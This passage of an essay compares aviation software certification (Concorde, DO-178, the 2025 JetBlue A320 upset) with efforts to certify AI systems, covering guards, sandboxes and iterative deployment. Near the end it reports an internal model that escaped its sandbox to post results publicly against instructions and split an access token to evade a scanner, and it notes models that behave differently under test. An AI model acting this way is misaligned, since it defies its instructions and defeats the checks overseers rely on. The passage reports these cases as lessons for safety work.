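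To improve on that reliability, manufacturers need service experience, which exposes problems that nobody thought to test for. They also need investigators to find the causes and engineers to refine the design. Finally, the design has to stay much the same, because many of the lessons are very specific, such as how metal cracks around one pattern of rivets in salty air. Boeing collects its lessons in a volume that engineers consult when they plan a new jet.

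Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost eighteen feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the skin into small panels so that a tear would open only one and release the pressure safely. But salt water had got between the layers of metal, and the resulting corrosion and cracks stopped this design from working. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. He thinks such accidents are more likely in innovative designs, and that engineers learn something new from them.

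If Downer is right, manufacturers learned how to make one kind of aircraft safe rather than how to make complex machines safe in general, and anyone with a very different design would have to start almost from the beginning.

### What Concorde adds

Downer's main example of a very different design is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and one of them crashed after taking off from Paris in July 2000, killing everyone on board.

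Concorde had one fatal crash in 27 years, but Downer counts only about 50,000 Concorde flights in that time, against 232 million by the Boeing 737. He concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

Both counts look wrong. British Airways reports just under 50,000 flights for its Concordes, and Air France flew the aircraft too, so the total may have been closer to 100,000. The 737 figure is probably far too high. It works out at about 23,500 flights a day, and Boeing had delivered roughly 4,500 737s by the end of 2003. Even if all of them had been flying since 1976, each would have had to make more than five flights a day, and most were delivered much later.

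Even with the corrected counts, Concorde was probably less safe than an aircraft that has one fatal crash in 2 million flights. If it had been equally safe, the chance of at least one crash in 100,000 flights would have been only about 5 percent. But a single crash is too little data to estimate how much less safe it was.

Concorde's operators had the warning they needed about twenty years before the crash, but didn't learn enough from it. In the crash, a tyre ran over a metal strip that had fallen off another aircraft, and a piece of the tyre hit a fuel tank. According to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*, Concorde's tyres had burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981. Engineers made some changes after those incidents, but they added linings to the fuel tanks only after the crash.

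### How far the argument covers software

On older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. With fly-by-wire, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Downer cites fly-by-wire as an example of the industry's caution, because manufacturers waited to put it in airliners until air forces had used it for decades.

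Engineers had limited experience with software flight controls when the Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, arrived in 1988. The F-16, the first fighter to go into production with purely electrical controls, had entered service around 1979, and its early versions used analogue circuits rather than software. Airbus could borrow the idea from fighters, but its engineers had to write new programs for an airliner, and those programs had no service record.

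Downer (2023) developed the argument into a book, *Rational Accidents*. In his article on the door plug, he cites an unusual combination of inputs, which can make software crash or behave erratically, as an example of the rare situations that tests miss. But software differs from metal in a relevant way.

Downer argues that tests and models can't establish extreme reliability, so experience must. With software, engineers can also examine the program itself. If they have proved mathematically that it always follows a rule, flying it for another million hours adds little to their confidence in the code.

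But a proof can't show that the rule is a good one. To write a requirement, engineers have to foresee which situations matter, and Downer says nobody can do this completely. His argument is therefore much stronger for requirements than for code. This matches the known failures, most of which came from software that met its requirements.

The A320's first years fit this too. A page from the University of Bielefeld lists fatal A320 accidents at Habsheim and Strasbourg in France, Bangalore in India, and Warsaw, all within six years of the aircraft entering service. The Boeing 757, which did not have fly-by-wire, had its first two fatal accidents in late 1995 and early 1996, about thirteen years after it entered service. The numbers are small, and none of the investigations blamed code for failing to meet its requirements. But some of the crews seem to have misunderstood what the automation was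 doing.

Near Strasbourg in 1992, an A320 descended much too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The crew probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which the display showed as "33". The display was working as designed, and only after the crash did it become clear how easily pilots could misread it. Airbus later changed it to show all four digits.

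Downer's argument also depends on designs staying stable, which even airframe designs don't always do. *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* says that aluminium aircraft became safe largely through trial and error, and that very little of what was learned applies to the composites now replacing aluminium.

Software changes faster still, and a small change can matter a lot. Boeing added MCAS, the function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, to what looked like an update of an aircraft with decades of service. Boeing had used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, where it took readings from two sensors instead of one. Downer says of aircraft in general that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they can't define precisely what a light modification is.

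### Why committees revised DO-178

Accidents could also have influenced flight software through DO-178, which committees have revised three times. But they gave other reasons for the revisions.

RTCA published the first version of DO-178 in 1982, when manufacturers were putting much more software into aircraft and engines but had no agreed way to show authorities that it was acceptable. The document described good industry practice in fairly general terms, and companies and authorities worked out what it meant as they applied it. By 1985 they had learned enough from this to justify a revision, DO-178A.

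In 1989 the FAA asked for another revision, which became DO-178B in 1992. An appendix to DO-178B explains that software technology had advanced in ways the previous committee hadn't foreseen, and that people were interpreting some crucial parts of the existing version in different ways.

DO-178C, dated December 2011, was mainly a response to new techniques, including formal methods, newer styles of programming, and tools that generate code from a model of the system. The committee also corrected known errors and inconsistencies. DO-178C came after the Warsaw accident and the upsets of 2005 and 2008, but it has only five more Level A objectives than DO-178B.

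The standard improved through experience, but mostly the experience of writing software and getting it approved. Some lessons from accidents may have reached the committees informally, through members who had dealt with faults in service.

Accidents have had a clearer effect on how engineers identify hazards and write requirements, which happens before DO-178C applies, than on how they check code. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical functions like MCAS. The law also made the FAA review its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

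### JetBlue flight 1230, 2025

The best recent example of learning from an incident involves flight control software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed safely.

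The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue found one ELAC faulty and replaced it. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, published by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, indicate that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

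On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The problem affected ELACs running software version L104. Airbus warned airlines that in the worst case the fault, which had already made one aircraft drop 100 feet, could move the elevators in a way that put more load on an aircraft than its structure could bear.

The same day, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. It required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued a similar order. The fix was to return to the previous software version, L103+. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*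 (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. Airlines had modified most of them by 1 December, according to TodoAlicante's *Airbus Resolves Issue Detected in A320 Family* (2025).

A software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Chips that resist this are bigger, heavier, slower and use more power, so airliners don't use them. Instead, several computers do the same calculation and the system ignores any result that differs from the others.

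Software can also protect against corrupted data. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the developers kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He says he is only guessing, but he suspects that L104 added a function that the other computer didn't cross-check, and that the software didn't have enough of this kind of protection.

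The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation, which was still open in August 2026. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor, according to the NTSB's account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The NTSB has not said that radiation caused the upset.

Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot problem when control switched between ELACs. Their lawyers also point out that the French agency did not mention radiation. The court has not yet ruled. Both explanations could be partly true, since corrupted data might have caused the switch.

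The response was an impressive example of learning from an incident. An order covering thousands of aircraft came 29 days after a minor upset, and nobody died. But EASA and the FAA had already published guidance on the hazard, and a companion document to DO-178C lists more than a dozen ways for software to guard against it. If Airbus and Daniels are right about the cause, the incident exposed a mistake in applying existing knowledge. The fix was to reinstall the earlier version, so it made the aircraft only about as safe as they had been before the update.

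### The 737 guidance error and the Bombardier displays

Two other software defects became public in 2026, neither of which is known to have hurt anyone.

The first affects some Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. If pilots abandon a landing and climb away (a missed approach), then change their planned route, an automatic guidance function may become unavailable, giving them more to do at a busy time. NBC News' *Boeing identifies 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature* (2026) reports that the error came from a cockpit software update, and that Boeing told all 737 operators about it in August 2026.

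Boeing seems to have known for longer, since *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (AirPro News, 2026) dates the discovery to 2024. It isn't clear whether a crew, a test or a review revealed the error. The FAA delayed its approval of the MAX 10, a new version of the aircraft, while it investigated. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the FAA decided the error was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. Boeing is working on a permanent fix.

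Some airlines had already protected themselves by not updating. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that this bug was only one of many that led US airlines to avoid new versions of the flight management software. As customers, these airlines chose the design stability that Downer describes.

The second defect is in Bombardier business jets with a head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. According to 商傳媒's *龐巴迪商務機HUD恐現錯誤資訊 美擬強制更新軟體* (2026), version 5.8 of the aircraft's software may fail to detect memory errors in a graphics chip at startup. The display should turn off if the memory is faulty, but it may instead show the wrong speed, altitude or approach path. The FAA says this could lead to a crash, although the ordinary cockpit displays are not affected.

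Transport Canada, the country's regulator, issued a directive in March 2026 after receiving a report of problems with the head-up display, according to *FAA Proposes AD Affecting 734 U.S.-Registered Bombardier Jets* (Daleo, 2026). It is not public who made the report or whether the problems appeared in flight. In November the FAA proposed a similar directive for 734 aircraft registered in the United States. Owners would have five years to install version 5.9, which would cost $35,618 per aircraft, according to *FAA Targets Head-Up Display Flaw in Bombardier Jets* (Ryan, 2026).

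| Defect | How it came to light | Authorities' response | Time allowed for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 flight control computers | An upset that injured 22 people | Emergency directives | Before the next passenger flight |
| 737 MAX guidance | Found after a software update, reportedly in 2024 | FAA review found no safety concern | No legal deadline |
| Bombardier head-up displays | A report of display problems | Canadian directive, then an FAA proposal | Five years |

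Authorities set these deadlines according to how much harm they think a defect could do before someone fixes it. If they underestimate the harm, aircraft may keep flying with a dangerous fault for years.

### What repairs can achieve

Repairs don't always work, and some introduce new faults. Peter Bishop, one of the researchers behind confidence bootstrapping, has modelled the effect of such imperfect repairs and concludes that finding and repairing faults still makes a fleet safer in the long run.

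A simple version of the reasoning starts with an aircraft type that has N dangerous faults when it enters service. Each time a fault causes a failure, engineers try to repair it, and they succeed with probability q. On average, a fault can then cause at most 1/q failures before it is gone. If a failure leads to a crash with probability a,

expected crashes over the fleet's life ≤ N × a / q

Suppose there are five faults, half of all repairs succeed, and one failure in 100 leads to a crash. On average, the faults will cause at most ten failures and 0.1 crashes. If the fleet flies 100 million hours, that is at most one crash per billion hours. If nobody repaired anything and each fault caused a failure once every million hours, the fleet would have 500 failures and five crashes.

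The formula has no term for how often each fault causes a failure. Engineers repair a fault sooner if it causes failures more often. This is why repairs can make a whole fleet safer than testing can establish beforehand.

The maximum number of failures rises if repairs introduce new faults. In this example, it doubles to 20 if one repair in four adds a new dangerous fault. If repairs add as many faults as they remove, there is no maximum.

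The calculation also assumes that engineers repair a fault before it causes another failure, but the fleet keeps flying while they look for the cause. At ten hours a day each, 6,000 A320s would have flown about 1.7 million hours in the 29 days between the JetBlue upset and the emergency directive. A fault that causes one failure per million hours would be expected to cause one or two more failures in that time.

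The outcome depends most on the chance that a failure leads to a crash. If that chance is one in 100, the fleet in the example will probably complete its service life without a crash. If every failure led to a crash, the fleet could lose ten aircraft with the same faults and repairs. Fixing software after it fails works well in aviation largely because pilots, backups and other safeguards make most software failures survivable.

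### Where the lessons came from

Engineers have learned a lot from fatal crashes about what software should do. The Strasbourg crash led to a change in a display. Ladkin writes that after the Warsaw crash, specialists discussed at length, mostly in private, how much such systems depend on their specifications. After the two 737 MAX crashes, authorities grounded the aircraft until Boeing had rewritten MCAS. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA made the new software mandatory in November 2020.

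But deaths can't have taught engineers how to write code that meets its requirements, because no investigator has blamed a passenger crash on code that didn't. The A320's fly-by-wire software was new in 1988, and the Boeing 777's was new in 1995. If careful checking before service had achieved little, and accidents had been needed to reveal most of the errors, coding errors should have caused crashes in these aircraft's first years, but investigators attributed none to them.

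Incidents have revealed both kinds of mistake, and they are probably the main way engineers find the faults that remain after approval. Several of the best-known incidents involved updates or redesigns, so part of learning from incidents is undoing damage from recent changes. This is valuable, but it doesn't make aircraft safer than they were before those changes.

Flight software also benefits from lessons learned on other parts of the aircraft. The target of one in a billion came partly from the accident record of earlier jets. Engineers used backups for hydraulics and engines before they used them for computers. Investigators, reporting systems and airworthiness directives existed before software was common, so the industry already had a way to deal with software faults when they appeared. Some of these lessons came from accidents that killed many people, including the Comet crashes, but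 the lessons were general enough to apply to software that had never flown.

The rest comes from work done before service, and its share is hard to measure because companies don't publish the faults they find. Flight testing can explain only part of that share. Boeing flew the MAX 10 for a little over 2,060 hours before seeking final approval, far too few to reveal a fault that causes one failure in a million hours. If such faults are rare in new aircraft, that is mostly because engineers avoided making them or found them by reviewing, analysing and testing the software on the ground.

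## Can an AI model be certified the way flight software is?

Checking flight software on the ground works partly because people wrote the code and other people can read it. To make a neural network, engineers instead write a short program that does arithmetic on its input using numbers called weights. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The weights determine what the network does, but nobody chose them one by one, and a large network has billions of them.

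### A small network for the thrust reversers

The rule for reverse thrust was A and (B or C): there must be weight on the wheels (A), and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the height is below the limit (C). A very small network can carry out this rule. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false:

first neuron = max(0, a + b − 1)

second neuron = max(0, a + c − 1)

score = first neuron + second neuron − 0.5

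The network permits reverse thrust if the score is above zero. The first neuron is 1 only if A and B are both true, and the second is 1 only if A and C are both true.

Every input weight here is 1. Suppose training had instead produced a weight of 2 on c, making the second neuron max(0, a + 2c − 1).

| Test | First neuron | Second neuron, weight 1 | Reverse thrust | Second neuron, weight 2 | Reverse thrust |
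|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | 1 | 0 | Permitted | 0 | Permitted |
| FTF | 0 | 0 | Locked | 0 | Locked |
| TFF | 0 | 0 | Locked | 0 | Locked |
| TFT | 0 | 1 | Permitted | 2 | Permitted |
| FFT | 0 | 0 | Locked | 1 | Permitted |

The second version passes the four tests that achieved MC/DC for the ordinary program, but it permits reverse thrust in the FFT case, when the aircraft is about to land. It follows the rule (A and B) or C, which the programmer wrote earlier by mistake when misplacing the brackets.

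A colleague could see misplaced brackets in the code, but the two networks have identical code. It multiplies, adds, replaces negative sums with zero and compares the score with zero, and any single test runs all of it. The code contains only two kinds of decision, whether a neuron's sum is above zero and whether the score is, and each has one condition. Two tests, TTF and FTF, are therefore enough for full MC/DC, but they don't distinguish the safe network from the dangerous one.

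Code coverage is meant to reveal missing tests and code that no requirement explains. It fails for neural networks because their unwanted behaviour comes from the weights rather than the code. A network with a billion weights can run on much the same code as a small one, so a few tests can cover the code for either. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved full code coverage of a network.

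A tester can run all eight combinations of three true-or-false inputs. But even an image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Training wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake either. If the training examples were the first four rows of the table, both networks would match them perfectly, so nothing in the examples would favour the safe one.

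### The other conditions

Certification also relies on complete requirements, traceability, a design that people understand, a fixed version and tests that resemble real use. Only the fixed version is easy to provide for a neural network, because developers can freeze the weights after training and put them under version control like any other software. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet DO-178C's objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance at any software level, though developers may have to track very large training datasets.

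Traceability is much harder. It's easy to say what each neuron is for in the small network, but according to Dmitriev and colleagues, it is practically impossible to link particular weights to particular functions in a large one. Engineers therefore can't match each requirement to a part of the large network that carries it out, or find parts that serve no requirement.

A company can write a requirement that a camera system detect debris on a runway, and specify how often it must succeed, but it can't write the lower-level requirements that define what debris looks like in terms of pixels. If engineers knew those rules, they might not need a neural network. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements.

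The training examples largely take the place of the missing rules, so a gap in the examples is like a missing requirement. The examples can also be wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, training takes so much data that developers often have another AI system label it, and the resulting labels are not high quality.

Researchers trying to understand the design of AI models have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby say this still falls well short of showing that a property holds in all circumstances, which certification requires.

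Tests are also less informative for a network. Someone testing ordinary code can try a few values from each range, because the code usually treats all the values in a range alike. Networks are less predictable, and a small change to the input can change the output. Researchers have made a network misclassify images by changing them in ways people can't see, and small stickers on a traffic sign can have the same effect.

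Developers of a specialised network can at least describe the conditions in which it will operate and collect test data that represents them, whereas developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't list everything its users will ask. Some AI models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which weakens test results as evidence.

### A route through Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for a neural network to meet the existing standard at Level D, the lowest level that has any objectives. They treat training as part of system design, which comes before software development. Engineers write the system requirements in words, and these also serve as the high-level software requirements. The trained network, a long series of arithmetic operations, serves as the low-level requirements, which programmers turn into code.

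This works because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code at Level D, so developers don't have to trace or review the weights or measure code coverage. They do have to test the finished program against its high-level requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs, but they can do this without examining the network's internals. The network must also not keep learning in service.

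DO-178C has a category for data files that change how a program behaves, and a neural network's weights seem to belong in it. But developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They therefore avoid the category.

Their analysis shows that the standard permits a network at Level D, although the network is no easier to understand. From Level C upwards, developers must examine the detailed design and the code, so the problems return. Testing the network on separate data might satisfy some of the extra objectives, but not those for traceability and coverage.

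### What aviation authorities allow so far

EASA has been writing guidance for learned components at higher levels. Its March 2024 concept paper further developed the guidance on learning assurance, a version of development assurance adapted to training. Developers have to provide evidence that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network works well enough on data it was not trained on.

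EASA said it would not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B. It cited limited experience with using the guidance and the lack of an agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

| Route | How the network learns | Highest software level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, as Dmitriev and colleagues apply it | From examples, before service | D | Standard in use since 2012 |
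| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | From labelled examples | C | Published in 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | From unlabelled data | D | Published in 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | From labelled examples, before service | C | Draft |

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Some only assist people, some can act under a person's oversight, and the most advanced act with little or no supervision. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI regulations, which cover the first two kinds. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be. The proposal also prohibits learning during operation, so developers have to retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

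These rules are not final. Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that act without close supervision.

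EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover.

The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

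According to the slides, the draft treats the safety of a learned component as a matter of performance, with thresholds to reach and an accepted amount of error. A network that misses one piece of debris in 100 could be acceptable if the rest of the system can handle the misses. DO-178C, by contrast, requires developers to show that the program meets its requirements, not just that it usually does.

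The systems now being demonstrated are modest. Ryan describes a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information and compares options while the pilot makes the decision. The assistant was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

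### Putting guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to certify it as free of faults. They would trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check or limit what it does.

One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that an AI system flies within a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and if the aircraft leaves the block, an ordinary guidance system takes over. Engineers can certify both of these ordinary systems in the usual way. Being outside the block is easy to define and measure, so they don't need to know why the AI system flew where it did.

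Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, as it would on a public road.

A good guard can make an AI system much safer. Suppose the system proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 uses, and engineers estimate a one in 1,000 chance that the guard has any faults. The chance of harm in any one use is then at most about one in a million. The two chances can be multiplied because a guard without faults works even in situations that are hard for the AI system.

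Two AI systems that check each other can't be assumed to fail independently, because both may fail in the same difficult situation. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a second, differently designed system to improve reliability, but there is no feasible way to show by how much.

The main difficulty with guards is that they need accurate information about the world, and sometimes only AI can supply it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

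A guard with its own simple sensor could brake for any kind of object ahead. But it might brake too often or too sharply, and a forward collision is only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. They also mention dozens of reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency services in San Francisco, which a collision guard would not prevent.

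### Trusting the model itself

The alternative is to gather enough evidence about the model itself, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. EASA's learning assurance largely attempts this, though its framework also allows measures outside the model to deal with the remaining risk. A system with better perception can also detect a hazard earlier than a crude guard and respond less abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need both approaches.

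How far evidence from the model can support certification depends on how rare its failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate Level D with one failure in 1,000 and Level C with one in a million, although DO-178C itself assigns no failure rates. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to support the first figure and 3 million to support the second. That may be possible for a network that does one job in well-defined conditions, so a limit of Level C seems reasonable. For existential risks from AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one in a trillion, though they call all their failure rates speculative. Supporting that figure would take about 3 trillion tests without a failure.

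Mathematical guarantees could avoid this problem. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings behave, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. For the thrust reversers, the world model would describe how aircraft land, the specification would require that the reversers never open in flight, and the verifier would show that the system meets this requirement in every landing the world model allows.

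In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) credit this proposal with recognising more of the engineering process than other AI safety frameworks they had examined, though they call proposals of this kind speculative in their longer report. The other frameworks relied on methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the fox guarding the henhouse.

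But Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps for engineering a critical system and find only three in the proposal: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. The proposal doesn't explicitly cover looking for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, or making an overall case that the system is safe. They consider these the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong, which fits aviation's experience with wrong requirements.

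This criticism is fair, but work on verification is still worthwhile. Aviation can verify its software with code reviews and tests because people can read the code. Verification of neural networks is still unsolved, so AI needs progress on both verification and requirements.

### Where guards run out

Guards become harder to build when the model is general-purpose. Its developer doesn't know where people will use it, and so can't describe the environment or find the hazards in it. Bloomfield and Rushby say the companies building particular applications have to do this instead. Authorities similarly approve flight software only as part of a particular aircraft.

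In a narrow application, an ordinary guard can still be useful. Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its bills. A guard can block any payment above a set amount or to an unknown account, because it can read the amount and the account number. But it can't tell whether an invoice from a known supplier is fraudulent without information about what the company ordered and received.

Written answers are even harder to check. An explanation of how a poison works might help a doctor or a murderer. A guard would need information about who is asking and what they will do with the answer, and someone would have to define harm precisely enough for a program to check. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers looking for hazards in AI systems may have to ask whether an output is a lie, biased or offensive, though no sensor measures these things. In practice the guard would probably be another AI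 model, which would need its own evidence of safety and might miss the same cases as the model it checks.

Engineers can instead limit what a model can reach. The sandboxes that LeCun blamed for the Hugging Face incident are guards of this kind. A sandbox doesn't need a definition of harm, and engineers can review and test it like any other ordinary software. It can support a strong safety argument if it makes the harm impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. But people want AI agents to send emails, write software and spend money, and each permission makes the sandbox less useful as a guard.

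### What cheap proofs change

A mathematical proof would have caught the mistake that coverage missed. In the small network, a is 0 when there is no weight on the wheels, so the first neuron is max(0, b − 1) and the second is max(0, c − 1). Since b and c are never more than 1, both neurons are 0, the score is −0.5, and the reversers stay locked. With the mistaken weight of 2, the second neuron is max(0, 2c − 1), which is 1 when the height is below the limit, so the proof fails in the dangerous case where the aircraft is low but has no weight on its wheels.

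Proofs about software have been expensive because they take scarce experts a long time. In 2026 AI systems became able to write proofs of very hard mathematical results in a form that a computer can check line by line. Engineers who use such a proof have to trust the checker and understand what was proved, but they don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. EASA takes a similar position on AI tools in general, saying that they may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

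This may matter most for ordinary software. An AI system that stays on the ground could write conventional code for an aircraft, or for a guard, along with a proof that the code meets its requirements. People could still read that code and trace it to its requirements, so it could go through certification like any other flight software.

But proofs would mainly improve verification, which aviation already does well. Even if engineers had proved that the braking software on the Lufthansa A320 followed its rule, the aircraft would still have run off the runway in Warsaw.

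For neural networks, easily produced proofs help with properties that someone can state mathematically, such as a limit on how far a network can move a control surface. Before anyone can prove that a network will stop for pedestrians, someone must define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Some desirable properties are also false of a given network, so no AI system can prove them. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign may make the network misread it.

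AI can help with specifications too. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to be useful for turning written statements into formal ones. An AI system might also point out that an aircraft could touch down on one set of wheels first, and propose a better rule for the thrust reversers. A proof checker could then confirm that the code follows the new rule, but it couldn't rule out other landings for which the rule is wrong.

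## Does aviation's record support making AI safe by trial and correction?

Engineers can't yet certify a large AI model the way they certify flight software. People who cite aviation may answer that this hardly matters, because aviation became safe through use and correction, and AI can too. Written out, their argument is:

1. Aviation became very safe.
2. It became safe by iteration.
3. AI resembles aviation in the ways that matter.
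4. So iteration will make AI safe.

The record of flight software supports the claim that aviation became very safe. It weakens the claim that iteration was responsible, but how much depends on what counts as iteration. Iteration can mean learning from crashes alone, or from testing, incidents and staged release as well. It can also mean only that nobody could have worked out how to make aircraft safe before any existed.

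### If iteration means learning from crashes

No investigator has blamed a passenger crash on flight software code that failed to meet its requirements. The strong version of the argument, that crashes taught aviation most of what it needed to know, is therefore wrong about this code.

A defender of trial and correction can argue that engineers learned from crashes how to do the hardest part of their job, which is writing the safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all the failures of modern aircraft to requirements that didn't deal with some hazard, and they consider good safety requirements extremely difficult to write and check. AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since nobody can write down everything a chatbot should and shouldn't do.

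This is a good defence, but a crash is not always the only way to find a bad requirement. When Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor, engineers already knew the rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Before the Warsaw crash, pilots already knew that an aircraft landing in a crosswind can touch down on one side first. Watching crews in a simulator might have revealed the misreading of "33" that contributed to the Strasbourg crash. Strasbourg, Warsaw and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 435 people. Better hazard analysis could plausibly have prevented most of those deaths, though that is much easier to say afterwards.

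The strong version of the argument is therefore partly true of requirements and false of code. It is also uncomfortable to apply to AI, because it implies that AI will need fatal accidents of its own. LeCun accepts that some people may get hurt in the process.

### If it also means testing and staged release

Most people who defend iteration mean something broader. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks) to arrive in one jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

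*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a detailed example involving an internal model designed to work on a problem for a very long time. Some OpenAI staff had been using the model, and for one task they told it to post the results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two and had its program join the pieces later, so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

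OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole series of actions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment."

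Flight testing is a close parallel to making AI safe by trial and correction. It led Airbus to redesign part of the A330's software before any passengers flew, though the new design contained the flaw behind the upset on Qantas flight 72.

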